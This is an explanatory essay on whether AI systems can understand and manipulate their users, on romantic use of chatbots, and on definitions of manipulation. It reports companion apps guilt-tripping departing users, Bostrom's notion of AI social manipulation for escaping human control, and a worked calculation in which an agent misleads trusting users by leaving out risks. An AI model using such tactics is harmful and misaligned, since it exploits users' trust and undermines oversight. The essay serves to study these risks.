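# Whether AI systems can understand and manipulate the people who use them, and how many people use them for romance

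## The two questions and how they are connected

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. People use chatbots to draft letters, fix code and plan holidays. Some also talk to them as they would to a friend or a lover. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI systems by early 2026. Apps that sell companionship had attracted tens of millions of users.

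The first of the two questions is whether AI systems can understand and steer people well enough for it to matter. Suppose a man has moved to a new city for work. Late on a Friday, he asks a chatbot for a curry recipe that serves one and adds that he has got used to cooking for one. The chatbot gives him the recipe, then asks whether he has met anyone since the move. It seems to have noticed that he is lonely. The question is whether it really has, and what it could get him to do as a result. Some people argue that any AI system able to get things done in the world must be good at understanding and steering people, because most goals depend on other people's cooperation.

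The other question is how many people use a chatbot for romance, meaning they treat it as a partner or flirt with it. The man with the curry does not count so far. He still would not count if he asked for help with a message to a woman at work, because the chatbot would only be giving him advice about love.

### Why romance enters the argument

People often cite the number of users who turn to AI for romance as evidence that AI systems can understand and manipulate people. They reason that if many people have fallen in love with software, it already appeals to one of their deepest needs, and that something with so much influence over a person can presumably influence them in other ways too.

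Writers have linked chatbot romance to manipulation for about as long as the current generation of chatbots has existed. Chow (2023), in *Why People Are Confessing Their Love For AI Chatbots*, reported for *Time* that chatbots had been professing love and users had been "falling hard", and warned that this could open people up to emotional manipulation. Gizmodo's *AI Could Lull Humans Into a False Sense of Complacency* describes a British paper on the dangers of AI that went further, arguing that chatbots could build emotional relationships with people and then exploit their trust to make them do the chatbots' bidding. The paper cited a man who had spent time with a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early language model, and called himself "happily retired from human relationships". In an essay that Picciano reposted as *Yuval Noah Harari asks*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari similarly argued that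 bots need no feelings of their own and only have to learn to make people feel attached to them.

The retired man's remark is weak evidence for the British paper's claim. It shows that he is attached to the chatbot, but not that the chatbot got him to do anything, except possibly retire. He may already have been leaning towards retiring before he started using it.

*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the days of GPT-3, gives a better reason to connect the two subjects. It argues that canvassers and advertisers change few minds in short encounters, and that evolution has probably made people hard for strangers to manipulate. Friends and partners are likely to have far more effect on what a person thinks, and an AI companion doesn't have their limits on time. The essay proposes a test in which someone builds an AI persona for one particular person, who may talk to it as much as he likes.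 The persona passes if there is about an even chance that, after some months, he has formed an emotional bond with it and wants to continue, that it sways his opinions as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, and that its maker can fully control which opinions it conveys. The author gave a 30% chance that such a companion would be possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, but called the figures "very made-up numbers".

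Figures on romantic use can help confirm the bond in that test. But researchers have to measure opinions to find out how far the persona sways them and whether its maker can choose the direction.

Even the number of people who use AI for romance is disputed. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 30 people in romances with AI for *The AI Amplifier Effect*, begin by stating that millions of people are now in love with AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI Companion Piece* that people mostly use AI companions for things other than romance or erotica. Both could be right, since one per cent of a billion users is ten million people.

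Some writers think AI romance deserves attention even if it has no further consequences. In *We need to prepare for ‘addictive intelligence’*, Pataranutaporn and Mahari argue that worries about AI focus on "subversion rather than seduction", meaning systems that escape control, when the pull of an AI companion is a nearer danger. On their view, the man with the curry could come to harm simply by preferring the chatbot to the city outside, even if nobody ever used it to change his vote.

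### How a chatbot produces a reply

Every current chatbot of this kind contains a language model, and the chatbot's question about the move came out of that model's training. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model predicts what comes next in passages from an enormous collection of text. Whenever a prediction is off, the training procedure slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model. After billions or trillions of examples, the model can assign a probability to every possible next piece of text, given all the text before it. To write, the system picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats.

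Language models learn to predict text, most of which people wrote. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a theory from the company that makes the chatbot Claude, argues that a model that predicts well must have learned to simulate characters, because accurately predicting the next line of a quarrel or a novel requires some grasp of the characters. For example, messages from people who are new in town and eating alone tend to continue in some ways and not in others, and a good predictor will have learned the pattern. To make a chatbot, developers lay the text out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the model writes the assistant's lines.

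Post-training then shapes how the assistant behaves. Developers train the model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others, often based on which replies people prefer. Anthropic trains Claude this way to respond warmly and empathetically, though the company also thinks human-like behaviour would appear by default, without much effort. So the friendly follow-up question probably comes from both the many examples of such questions in human writing and later training that favoured such replies.

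Anthropic's theory is that post-training refines the assistant character without changing its basic nature. The company is confident that this is an important part of the truth but unsure whether it is the whole of it, because post-training might also give a model goals beyond writing plausible text. In the longer version of the theory, Anthropic illustrates that possibility with a masked monster, a model with its own agency that only playacts the assistant. The character's traits are a fair guide to how a chatbot will treat a lonely user if the character is all there is, but they could mislead if something else also drives the model's behaviour.

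When the man writes, the model's information about him consists of text. Some of it is instructions from the company that runs the product, which he normally does not see. The company might instruct the model to give brief, friendly answers or to play a girlfriend called Mia. The text also includes the conversation so far. The model itself does not ordinarily change between conversations, so many products add stored memory, which consists of notes from earlier chats that the software includes in the text. With a note that the man lives alone and has just moved, the chatbot can ask on Monday how his weekend went. The user model is everything the system represents or infers about him from this text. Pang and colleagues regard memory as perhaps the most critical feature for romance, because it lets users believe in a lasting relationship, even a virtual marriage.

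### Chatbots, agents, assistants and companion apps

A language model is one component of a product. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, filters and a connection to the web. Other software can turn a model into an agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal. A plain chatbot can suggest evening classes to the lonely man as a good way to meet people, while an agent with access to his calendar and email could find a climbing class, book a place and write to the instructor.

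The claim about ability is mainly about agents, whereas most of what researchers know about romance concerns people talking to chatbots. That gap is closing because, as *A Life of Its Own* (2026) observes, companions and assistants increasingly run on the same agent software. A companion differs from an assistant in its purpose, which is to form a relationship, and in the settings that serve that purpose.

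Chatbots fall into two groups by purpose: general-purpose assistants, which companies sell for any task, and companion apps, which companies build to act as a friend or partner. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are the best-known assistants, while Replika and Character.AI are companion apps. A companion app may act as a friend, mentor, relative or lover, as *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) points out. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five companion apps, distinguishes them from assistants by their marketing, which is usually explicit. For example, one app's store page offers a "Virtual Wife, or Loving Boyfriend".

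Users pay less attention to the line between companion apps and general assistants. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 of Replika, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, and interviewed 30 heavy users. They found people using Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. The sample consists of enthusiasts, so it cannot show how common this is among ordinary users, but it does show that a product's label is a poor guide to how people use it.

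People can also move from practical use to romance without meaning to. Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, describes a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts, identified as Vera, who began using AI in 2023 for small jobs such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. In November 2025, she and her customised version of Claude, whom she calls Theodore, confessed their love for each other. She said she had not set out to find an AI companion and that "it just kind of happened."

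A survey that asks only about companion apps will miss Vera, but one that counts everyone who confides in ChatGPT will include the man with the curry. Earlier research is also hard to apply to her. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) notes that general-purpose chatbots are gaining popularity for companionship, while earlier studies mostly looked at role-play apps such as Replika, whose users had usually set out to find a companion.

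### Understanding, predicting, influencing and being inclined to influence

Writers on this subject often conflate four things that can occur separately: understanding a person, predicting them, influencing them, and being inclined to influence them.

A chatbot understands the man, in the sense used here, if its user model correctly represents him as lonely, wanting company, and too proud to say so. A kind reply is weak evidence of that. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple script that imitated conversation, and was horrified when users readily credited it with deep understanding and empathy. A person in love with a chatbot may sincerely report that it knows them better than anyone, but this doesn't establish that it does, because people can feel understood when they aren't.

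Prediction concerns what the man will do, such as whether he will come back tomorrow or would go to the climbing class. A company could forecast his return without understanding anything about him, if its records showed that people who write after midnight usually come back within a day. His sister may understand his loneliness perfectly but have no idea whether he would go to the class. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability that combines understanding and prediction, in which a person works out what others believe, want and intend, and uses that to predict what they will do.

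Influencing a user means changing what they believe or do from what it would otherwise have been, and the only good way to detect this is to compare users with similar people who didn't use the system. Suppose 30 in every 100 lonely users phone a friend in the week after talking to a chatbot, and 22 in every 100 do so in a similar group who never talked to it. The chatbot's influence is the difference, eight percentage points, because the other 22 would have phoned anyway. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that systems may persuade people even if nobody built them to. It also forecast that lasting relationships with human-like systems would make those systems more persuasive.

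A user's affection for an AI system does not necessarily give it influence of this kind. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, a sceptical survey of the research, cites a 1996 analysis of 69 studies in which flattery made people like the flatterer more but did not necessarily earn the flatterer any reward. Reliably changing minds over short periods is hard, and the reviewer doubts that extreme persuasion of individuals is a serious threat at present. But much of the evidence on flattery comes from workplaces, and a colleague's compliments are very different from months of nightly conversation with a persona one loves. The reviewer therefore asks for more research on long-term influence from AI companions.

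Inclination, or propensity, is how often a system tries to manipulate its users, meaning to persuade them by bypassing or weakening their ability to reason. The term doesn't imply that the system wants anything, and the behavior may come from training or from a company's instructions. People who test AI systems treat propensity separately from capability, because a chatbot that could keep a user up until three in the morning by making him feel guilty may never do it, and a less capable one may try every night and fail. De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found at least one manipulation tactic in more than 37% of the conversations in which users of companion apps said they were leaving, according to the Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025). That percentage measures attempts, which succeed only if users stay when they would otherwise have left.

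Two systems with equally good user models of the lonely man would get the same score on a test of understanding, but they could still treat him very differently. One might suggest the climbing class, while the other might tell him that nobody there would listen to him the way it does.

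## What counts as manipulating someone

Most people would call it manipulation when a chatbot tells the lonely man that nobody at the climbing class would listen to him the way it does. But the chatbot hasn't threatened him, and its remark may even be true, since few strangers there would listen to anyone for three hours. Explaining what is wrong with the remark requires a definition of manipulation, and philosophers, AI researchers and lawmakers use different ones.

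### Manipulation and its neighbours

Researchers at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and several universities wrote one definition with chatbots in mind. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" for any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could in theory resist. They divide it into rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation. A chatbot's output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

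- It is likely to convince people to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour.
- It works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
- It is likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves, or the quality of their decisions.

A chatbot that tells the man "The class takes beginners and costs £12" is using rational persuasion if the statement is true. Telling him "Nobody there would listen to you" exploits his fear of rejection. The chatbot knows nothing about the people in the class, and if he believes the remark, he will never meet them.

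Coercion differs from both because it leaves a person no real choice. An agent with access to the man's email would coerce him if it threatened to forward his private messages to his employer unless he kept paying for it. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, for instance by telling him the class is full when it isn't. The DeepMind researchers treat it as a special case of manipulation. Manipulation can also work without a false belief, for instance by playing on a person's guilt until he gives in.

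Philosophers disagree about whether nudging is manipulation. A nudge changes how options are presented but leaves all of them open, as when an app puts a "phone a friend" button at the top of the screen. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat nudging as separate from manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the field, gives the example of a surgeon who says that an operation has a 90% survival rate. Some evidence suggests that more patients agree to it than if the surgeon had mentioned a 10% death rate. Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to put it one way or the other. The encyclopedia compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into each other, but a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out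 of the closing doors still does something wrong. Similarly, even if the surgeon can't avoid influencing patients, that doesn't excuse choosing a wording because it leads them into a mistake.

Real conversations mix these kinds of influence. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise but also shames a client about their body, and they concede that their distinction is hard to maintain in practice. It is easier to apply to single remarks than to whole conversations.

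### Hidden influence, faulty states of mind and pressure

The DeepMind definition draws on an older argument among philosophers about what manipulation does to a person. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as influencing people covertly, by finding and exploiting weak points in how they make decisions. This fits a feed that detects and exploits a user's tendency to buy things when he is tired. It fits guilt trips and nagging less well, because the target usually knows what is happening, as when a companion app acts hurt whenever he logs off.

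Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, began by observing that people who would never steal from their friends often manipulate them. On his account, beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal, and a manipulator tries to make someone's fall short of it. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't fit the situation. A manipulator can also get someone to dwell on something that hardly matters to their choice. The remark about the climbing class fits this account well, since it encourages a dread that a beginners' evening doesn't warrant.

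*Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes Noggle's account as influencer-centred, meaning that which emotions fit a situation depends on the view of the person doing the influencing. A friend who sincerely thinks the climbers are snobs, and says so, is mistaken but not manipulative. This standard makes sense for friends but is hard to apply to chatbots, because it is unclear whether a chatbot has its own view of how much dread is appropriate.

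Other philosophers treat manipulation as a kind of pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 1986 book on medical consent in which a doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes it to stay on good terms. Noggle's more recent work defines manipulation as causing mistakes, and tries to include such cases by treating surrender to pressure as the mistake of acting against one's own better judgement. This probably doesn't cover every case, because the patient may have sensibly decided that the doctor's goodwill is worth taking the drug for.

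Because of these difficulties, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that no list of conditions will capture manipulation, and that cases resemble the clearest examples more or less closely. The DeepMind definition does try to state conditions, but it doesn't require manipulation to be covert, which avoids the worst problem with definitions that do. It also covers emotions that override people's judgement even when they know they are feeling them, so it includes the sulking companion app.

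### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's capacity to reason and choose, caused by the way someone influenced him. Outcome harm comes from what he then believes or does. A chatbot might honestly give the man excellent evidence for eating better, and he might take the advice so far that he develops an eating disorder. In that case only the outcome is harmful. If the chatbot instead invents a statistic to frighten him into seeing a doctor, and the doctor catches an illness early, the process is harmful even though the outcome is good.

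Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always causes process harm, even when it changes nothing. This stretches the word "harm". If the man laughs at the remark about the class and goes climbing, it is hard to name anything he has lost. It would be more natural to say the chatbot treated him badly. Philosophers often describe manipulation as wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an action, but something weightier, such as saving a life, can justify the action.

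The distinction also determines what researchers measure. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative remarks as a proxy for process harm, and measured changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. They call the second measure "persuasive" rather than manipulative efficacy, because honest arguments in the same conversation may have caused some of the changes.

European law is much more concerned with outcomes. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the conditions for the ban on manipulation, all of which must be met. Someone must sell, deploy or use an AI system that employs "subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and they must cause significant harm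 or be reasonably likely to. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pushed for the wider wording, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

The ban generally doesn't cover applications that are unlikely to cause significant harm, according to the law firm DLA Piper's (2025) summary of the European Commission's guidelines. It also generally doesn't cover "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotions as well as reason if it explains the system's objectives and how the system works. If a companion app made a million users feel guilty enough to stay for ten more minutes one evening, it would have manipulated all of them by the DeepMind definition, but Article 5 probably wouldn't apply.

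Lawmakers had good reason to set a high threshold for manipulation, because a ban on every exaggeration would cover most advertising. Researchers have equally good reasons to use a lower one. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically inflict significant harm on volunteers, and that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. Before releasing a model, a developer can also observe its behavior far more reliably than it can predict the effects on users.

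### Whether a machine can manipulate without intending to

The DeepMind researchers' 2024 definition of manipulation refers to likely effects and doesn't mention intention. Their 2026 paper builds on that definition but describes manipulation as "deliberately" bypassing someone's capacity to reason. A chatbot may not intend anything, in which case its behaviour could fit only the 2024 definition.

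The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever makes people stay on a platform longest. It could easily end up sending messages that everyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. If manipulation requires intention, the algorithm isn't manipulating anyone, and perhaps its designers aren't either, because they didn't foresee the messages. A company could then avoid the charge of manipulation by letting software find tactics that its staff would be ashamed to propose.

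The requirement of intent is doubtful even for people. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and it seems fair to call this manipulative, although Joan doesn't consciously intend it. Small children do something similar. Still, Joan and the children want something from the people around them, and it isn't obvious that the algorithm does.

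A theory that ignores intention altogether has the opposite problem of counting too much as manipulation. In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, the philosopher Jessica Pepp and her co-authors describe a man called Daniel who feels a sudden desire, set off by another person, to get drunk and relive the excitement of an old relationship. The desire bypasses Daniel's reasoning, but the other person hasn't manipulated him. A theory that looks only at effects would wrongly count this as manipulation.

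Pepp and her co-authors consider several solutions. One is to adjust existing theories slightly so that they cover machines, but Daniel shows how easily a small adjustment can make too many things count as manipulation. Another is to set aside whether machines literally manipulate, as long as describing them that way helps people understand their dealings with them. That may be enough for a user deciding whether to trust an app, but a regulator deciding whether to fine the app's maker needs to know which apps count as manipulative. Pepp and her co-authors tentatively prefer to change the concept of manipulation so that people can use it to make better sense of machines.

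Daniel's case suggests what the change might be. His acquaintance didn't act because of the effect on him, whereas the algorithm's messages are on the platform because of their effect on users. A machine could therefore count as manipulating people when training or design has favoured a behaviour because it influences them, and it does so by weakening their reasoning. This definition doesn't require the machine to have intentions, and it doesn't count Daniel's acquaintance as manipulating him.

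Michael Klenk, another philosopher, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He thinks manipulators are people who want someone to do something and don't care whether their methods show that person a reason to do it. An algorithm that scores messages only by minutes of use fits this description, since a good reason and a trick get the same score if they keep people using the product equally long. European law has also moved away from requiring intention. Article 5 contains the word "purposefully", but DLA Piper reports that the Commission's guidelines do not require human intent to deceive.

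### Whether anyone could build the definition into an AI

A definition that is good enough for grading conversations may still be useless as a goal for an AI system. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that manipulation probably has no definition precise enough for that purpose. Steven Byrnes studies the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-like abilities or better, and wants to give such a system a motive that would stop it from gradually reshaping what people want. But people's wants aren't fixed to begin with. The lonely man may still be forming a preference between the city and his chatbot, and whatever the chatbot tells him will help to form it.

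Byrnes thinks the ordinary idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will. If Bob lies about what a button does and someone presses it, people trace the act back to Bob's will and see the other person as his instrument. Wants have causes, such as hunger, upbringing and last night's conversation, but this picture treats a person's will as having none. The better a system can predict the effects of those causes, the less reason it will have to treat a choice as beginning with the person. People also tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. Byrnes fears that an AI with a rule against manipulating people could gradually shift a society's values and classify every step as helpful advice.

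Byrnes considers several fixes. Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, suggested comparing what a person wants with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. Byrnes objected that plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied that he meant deep values rather than plans. Telling someone that a shop is closed changes only their plan, while harrowing stories about pigs might change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated the objection, but he still doesn't know how to train such an abstract distinction into the kind of AI he studies.

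Another possibility is an AI that doesn't care what people end up wanting. Byrnes thinks it would be a poor teacher, because explaining something difficult requires caring whether the listener understands, and what people understand affects what they want.

Two of Byrnes's readers give the best replies. One proposes that the AI should aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments fully, rather than to reach a particular conclusion. The other suggests checking whether the result depends on who is listening. A system that aims to keep people talking to it, for its own benefit or its maker's, will adjust its arguments until both the sociable man and the contented hermit come back to chat. A system that aims to advise them will encourage the sociable man to go to the climbing class and leave the hermit alone. Neither proposal relies on a will without causes, because both concern what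 the system is trying to bring about.

The replies have limits. The listener check works only for choices that depend on people's values, because everyone who understands a proof should reach the same conclusion. A system could also steer people by choosing which subjects to explain. Neither reader shows how to train the right aim into a machine, which was the problem Byrnes set out to solve. His argument is strongest against the hope of writing "don't manipulate" into an AI's goals and leaving it alone for decades. It is much weaker against using the concept to judge today's chatbots, where people can read the transcript and argue about borderline cases. Byrnes limits his argument to a possible future AI that works like a brain, and he declines to comment on language models.

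### Hard cases

Suppose a chatbot gives the man ten true facts in favour of the climbing class and none against it. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the mechanisms that can contribute to harmful persuasion, but barristers and charities do it openly, and their listeners know to allow for it. If the man asked for the case in favour, the chatbot has done what he asked. If he asked for a balanced view and the climbing wall pays the chatbot's maker a commission, the selection misleads him even though every fact is true.

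Flattery he asks for is easier to defend. Before a first date he might want the chatbot to tell him he's a catch, knowing it would say so to anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sarah Buss goes further and argues that winning someone's love often involves manipulation and may require it. But he asked only for a pep talk. If the chatbot uses his good mood to sell him a more expensive subscription, it is exploiting trust he gave it only for the pep talk.

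A companion app that says it will miss him is more troublesome. When his sister says it, she is probably telling the truth, and he has reason to take her feelings into account. El-Sayed and colleagues say that AI systems have no emotions, which would make the app's remark false. The remark might still be harmless as part of a romance he has chosen to play out, just as an actor doesn't manipulate an audience by weeping. But if the app says it as he tries to leave, it can make him feel guilty even if he knows it is fiction, and guilt about abandoning software is the kind of ill-fitting emotion that Noggle had in mind.

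A lie told out of kindness isn't rational persuasion either. Suppose the chatbot invents a statistic that most people come to the class alone, and the man goes and makes two friends. This is still manipulation by the DeepMind definition, though the EU's ban would not cover it. Cohen might see it as only a little social lubrication. The lie would be easier to excuse if nothing true could have persuaded him to go, but the chatbot could have suggested emailing the instructor to ask whether people usually come alone.

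The remaining case is a system that has only learned which phrases keep people talking. That alone doesn't make it manipulative, because people also keep talking when a conversation is interesting. It depends on the phrases. Asking him how he got on with the overhang is just a good question, but a system that has learned to say it will be sitting alone in the dark until he returns is manipulating him, whether or not anyone at the company ever read the line.

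## The argument that capable agents must be able to understand and steer people

A chatbot that has only learned which phrases keep people talking can manipulate them without planning anything. An agent that plans can arrive at the same phrases by working out in advance how a person would respond to each one. Some people argue that any agent able to get things done must be able to do this. Their argument has five steps:

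1. A capable agent reaches goals in the real world.
2. People's choices affect most such goals.
3. The agent therefore has to predict how people will respond to what it says and does.
4. An agent that predicts people's responses and picks its actions by their results can steer people.
5. Nothing in that process favours honest ways of steering them unless someone adds it.

Suppose a man asks an agent to get back the deposit on his old flat. His former landlady has the money, so the agent's success depends on what she decides to do. A polite reminder might be enough, or she might respond only to a threat of court action. If the agent can tell which will work and writes its email accordingly, it has steered her. An invented story about the man's sick mother might work better than either, and nothing in the task as described rules that out.

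### Bostrom's superpowers

The best-known source of the argument is *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about AI far more capable than people. Its sixth chapter lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, they are increasing its own intelligence, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation would help the AI escape human control, win support and get people to further its goals.

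Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that could outwit any con artist alive would still fall short if the world's con artists, advertisers and diplomats could match it together. He also expects AI systems to have very different mixtures of skills, though one that was good at AI research might use that to give itself social skills. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's central argument, summarises the chapter as claiming that a superintelligence would have the means to control any resource on earth, including people. That claim is about what an extremely powerful system could do, and it doesn't imply that an agent has to be good with people before it can do anything useful.

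In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that Bostrom's book relies on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". Bostrom uses it to mean being able to do most or all of the mental tasks people can do, having a lot of a single quantity like IQ, and being good at prediction and planning. An AI that can do nearly everything people can do will obviously be able to manipulate people, since people can. But the critic doubts that skill at prediction and planning would be enough, because manipulating someone also takes skills such as using language competently.

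"Capable" in the five-step argument is ambiguous in the same way. If a capable agent is one that can do whatever people can, the conclusion is true by definition. The argument is informative only if "capable" means something narrower, such as being good at reaching goals. A commenter replied to the critic by raising the possibility that a few features of the mind account for nearly all human reasoning ability, in which case an agent that was good at planning might need little else to be socially skilled. Today's language models have at least removed the worry about language.

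### What Carlsmith thinks an agent needs

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives persuasion a smaller role. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote the report about AI systems that might seek power over people. Such a system would have to beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering, strategy, hacking or social persuasion. It would also have to make plans using a model of the world good enough to represent what it could gain from power over people. Carlsmith lists payment, promises and coercion, as well as persuasion, as ways it might get people to work for it.

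His later essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* sets out what has to be true before an AI would rationally try to take over the world. Carlsmith notes that the same framework applies to milder misbehaviour, including manipulating people. Applied to the landlady, it comes to this:

- **Agency.** The agent can plan, a plan really is what produces its email, it sticks to the plan, and the plans it considers include manipulative ones.
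- **Motivation.** The agent cares about some result in the world, such as the return of the deposit, over a long enough period for the plan to pay off.
- **Incentives.** The best manipulative plan looks better to the agent than the best alternative, once it has taken everything into account.

These conditions are easier to meet for manipulation than for taking over the world. Someone going to get a coffee doesn't think of taking over the world to make sure they get it, and wouldn't have time to do it. A made-up story about a sick mother is a much more obvious idea, and it could work the same day.

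In a 2025 version of the framework, Carlsmith expects ordinary commercial development to produce agents that meet the first two conditions, or something close to them, because customers want agents that plan and get results. He is much less sure about incentives, which depend on how good the honest option is, how much the agent would gain by succeeding, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and how much it objects to what it would have to do along the way, which he calls inhibition.

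### Choosing the message with the highest expected value

A little arithmetic shows how these factors interact. For each message *m* that it could send, a planning agent can work out an expected value:

EV(*m*) = Σ P(*r* | *m*) × V(*r*)

Here *r* is a possible response, P(*r* | *m*) is the agent's estimate of how likely that response is if it sends message *m*, and V(*r*) is how much the response is worth to the agent. The Σ means adding up the results for all possible responses. The agent sends the message with the highest total. P depends on the agent's understanding of people. Any concern for honesty has to be included in V or in a rule about which messages the agent may send.

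Suppose the man's agent has found him a climbing weekend in the mountains and needs his approval to book it. Approval is worth 10 to the agent. If it tells him about all the risks, including that his insurance doesn't cover climbing, he has a 0.5 chance of approving. If it leaves out the awkward ones, the chance rises to 0.8, but he may find out, which would be worth -20 to the agent.

| What the agent tells him | Chance he approves | Chance he finds out | Expected value |
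|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| A selection | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 6 |
| A selection | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |

The agent does better by misleading the man if he has a 0.1 chance of finding out, and by telling him everything if the chance is 0.2. The two options are equal at 0.15. So an agent with no scruples and an unchanged goal can be honest or dishonest depending on how carefully the man reads his insurance policy.

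Better understanding can make the agent either more or less likely to mislead him. If the real chance of his finding out is 0.2 and the agent thinks it is 0.1, it will mislead him and get 4 on average. With a more accurate estimate, it would have been honest and got 5.

But suppose the agent has many users. Half check everything and have a 0.3 chance of finding out, while the other half trust the agent and have a 0.02 chance. If the agent can't tell them apart, the average chance is 0.16 and a selection is worth 4.8. Telling users everything is worth 5, so the agent does that for everyone. If it has a good user model, it can still tell the careful users everything but mislead the trusting ones with a selection, which is worth 7.6. This raises its average to 6.3.

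The example assumes that the agent weighs its options like this. Carlsmith makes roughly the same assumption but is open to relaxing it. He points out that even if a language model can plan, its words in a given case may not come from a plan. A chatbot that gives the man a one-sided account of the weekend may just be imitating the style of holiday brochures.

### Work that needs little insight into people

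People's choices do affect most things people ask of an assistant, but there are large exceptions. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, the system that beat the world's best Go players, as a planning agent, yet its model of the world is limited to the Go board. Proving theorems doesn't require a model of people either. Whether a proof passes in Lean, a program that checks proofs, depends only on whether every step follows.

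Much software work is similar, because a program either passes its tests or it doesn't. But the tests don't always capture what the customer wanted. Someone who asks for a faster website may mean that the checkout annoys people, and an agent that doesn't realise this may spend a day speeding up the wrong page. Avoiding that mistake takes only a modest understanding of people, and the agent can always ask the customer what they meant.

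Carlsmith's more general reason for caution is his impression that people have often been wrong when they predicted that AI would need an ability for a task because humans use it. For example, the self-driving cars of 2021 managed without much of the broad understanding that driving seems to require. They did have to predict what other road users were about to do, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, but they didn't have to know why he was crossing.

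An agent may also be able to make up for poor social skills with other resources, such as money. A commenter on *superintelligence 8 cognitive superpowers*, the LessWrong copy of the reading group's summary, suggests that an AI with plenty of money and ordinary social skills could get help that an AI without the money would need superhuman manipulation to get. In the deposit example, the agent could hire a lawyer.

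### How much an agent has to know about people

The step from reaching goals to predicting people has some mathematical support. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proves that, within its framework, an agent can't be good at a wide range of tasks without learning how its environment works. Some researchers had hoped that agents could do without this, because learning an accurate model of the real world is hard.

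The environment consists of a finite number of states. Each action moves the environment from one state to another with some fixed probability. Each goal consists of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. For every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's success rate only has to be at least some fraction of the best possible rate.

The proof works by giving the agent choices between goals. For example, the deposit agent could choose between getting replies to more than six of its next ten reminders and getting replies to six or fewer. If the agent is competent, its choice shows which outcome it has learned to treat as more likely. Repeating this with other thresholds, such as five and seven, gives an estimate of how often reminders get a reply. Richens and colleagues showed that anyone who can put enough such choices to a competent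 agent can reconstruct the probabilities that govern its environment, so the agent must contain that information.

They also proved a limit on how far the reconstruction can be out. If the true probability of some result is P, the maximum depth is *n* and the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent is δ, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

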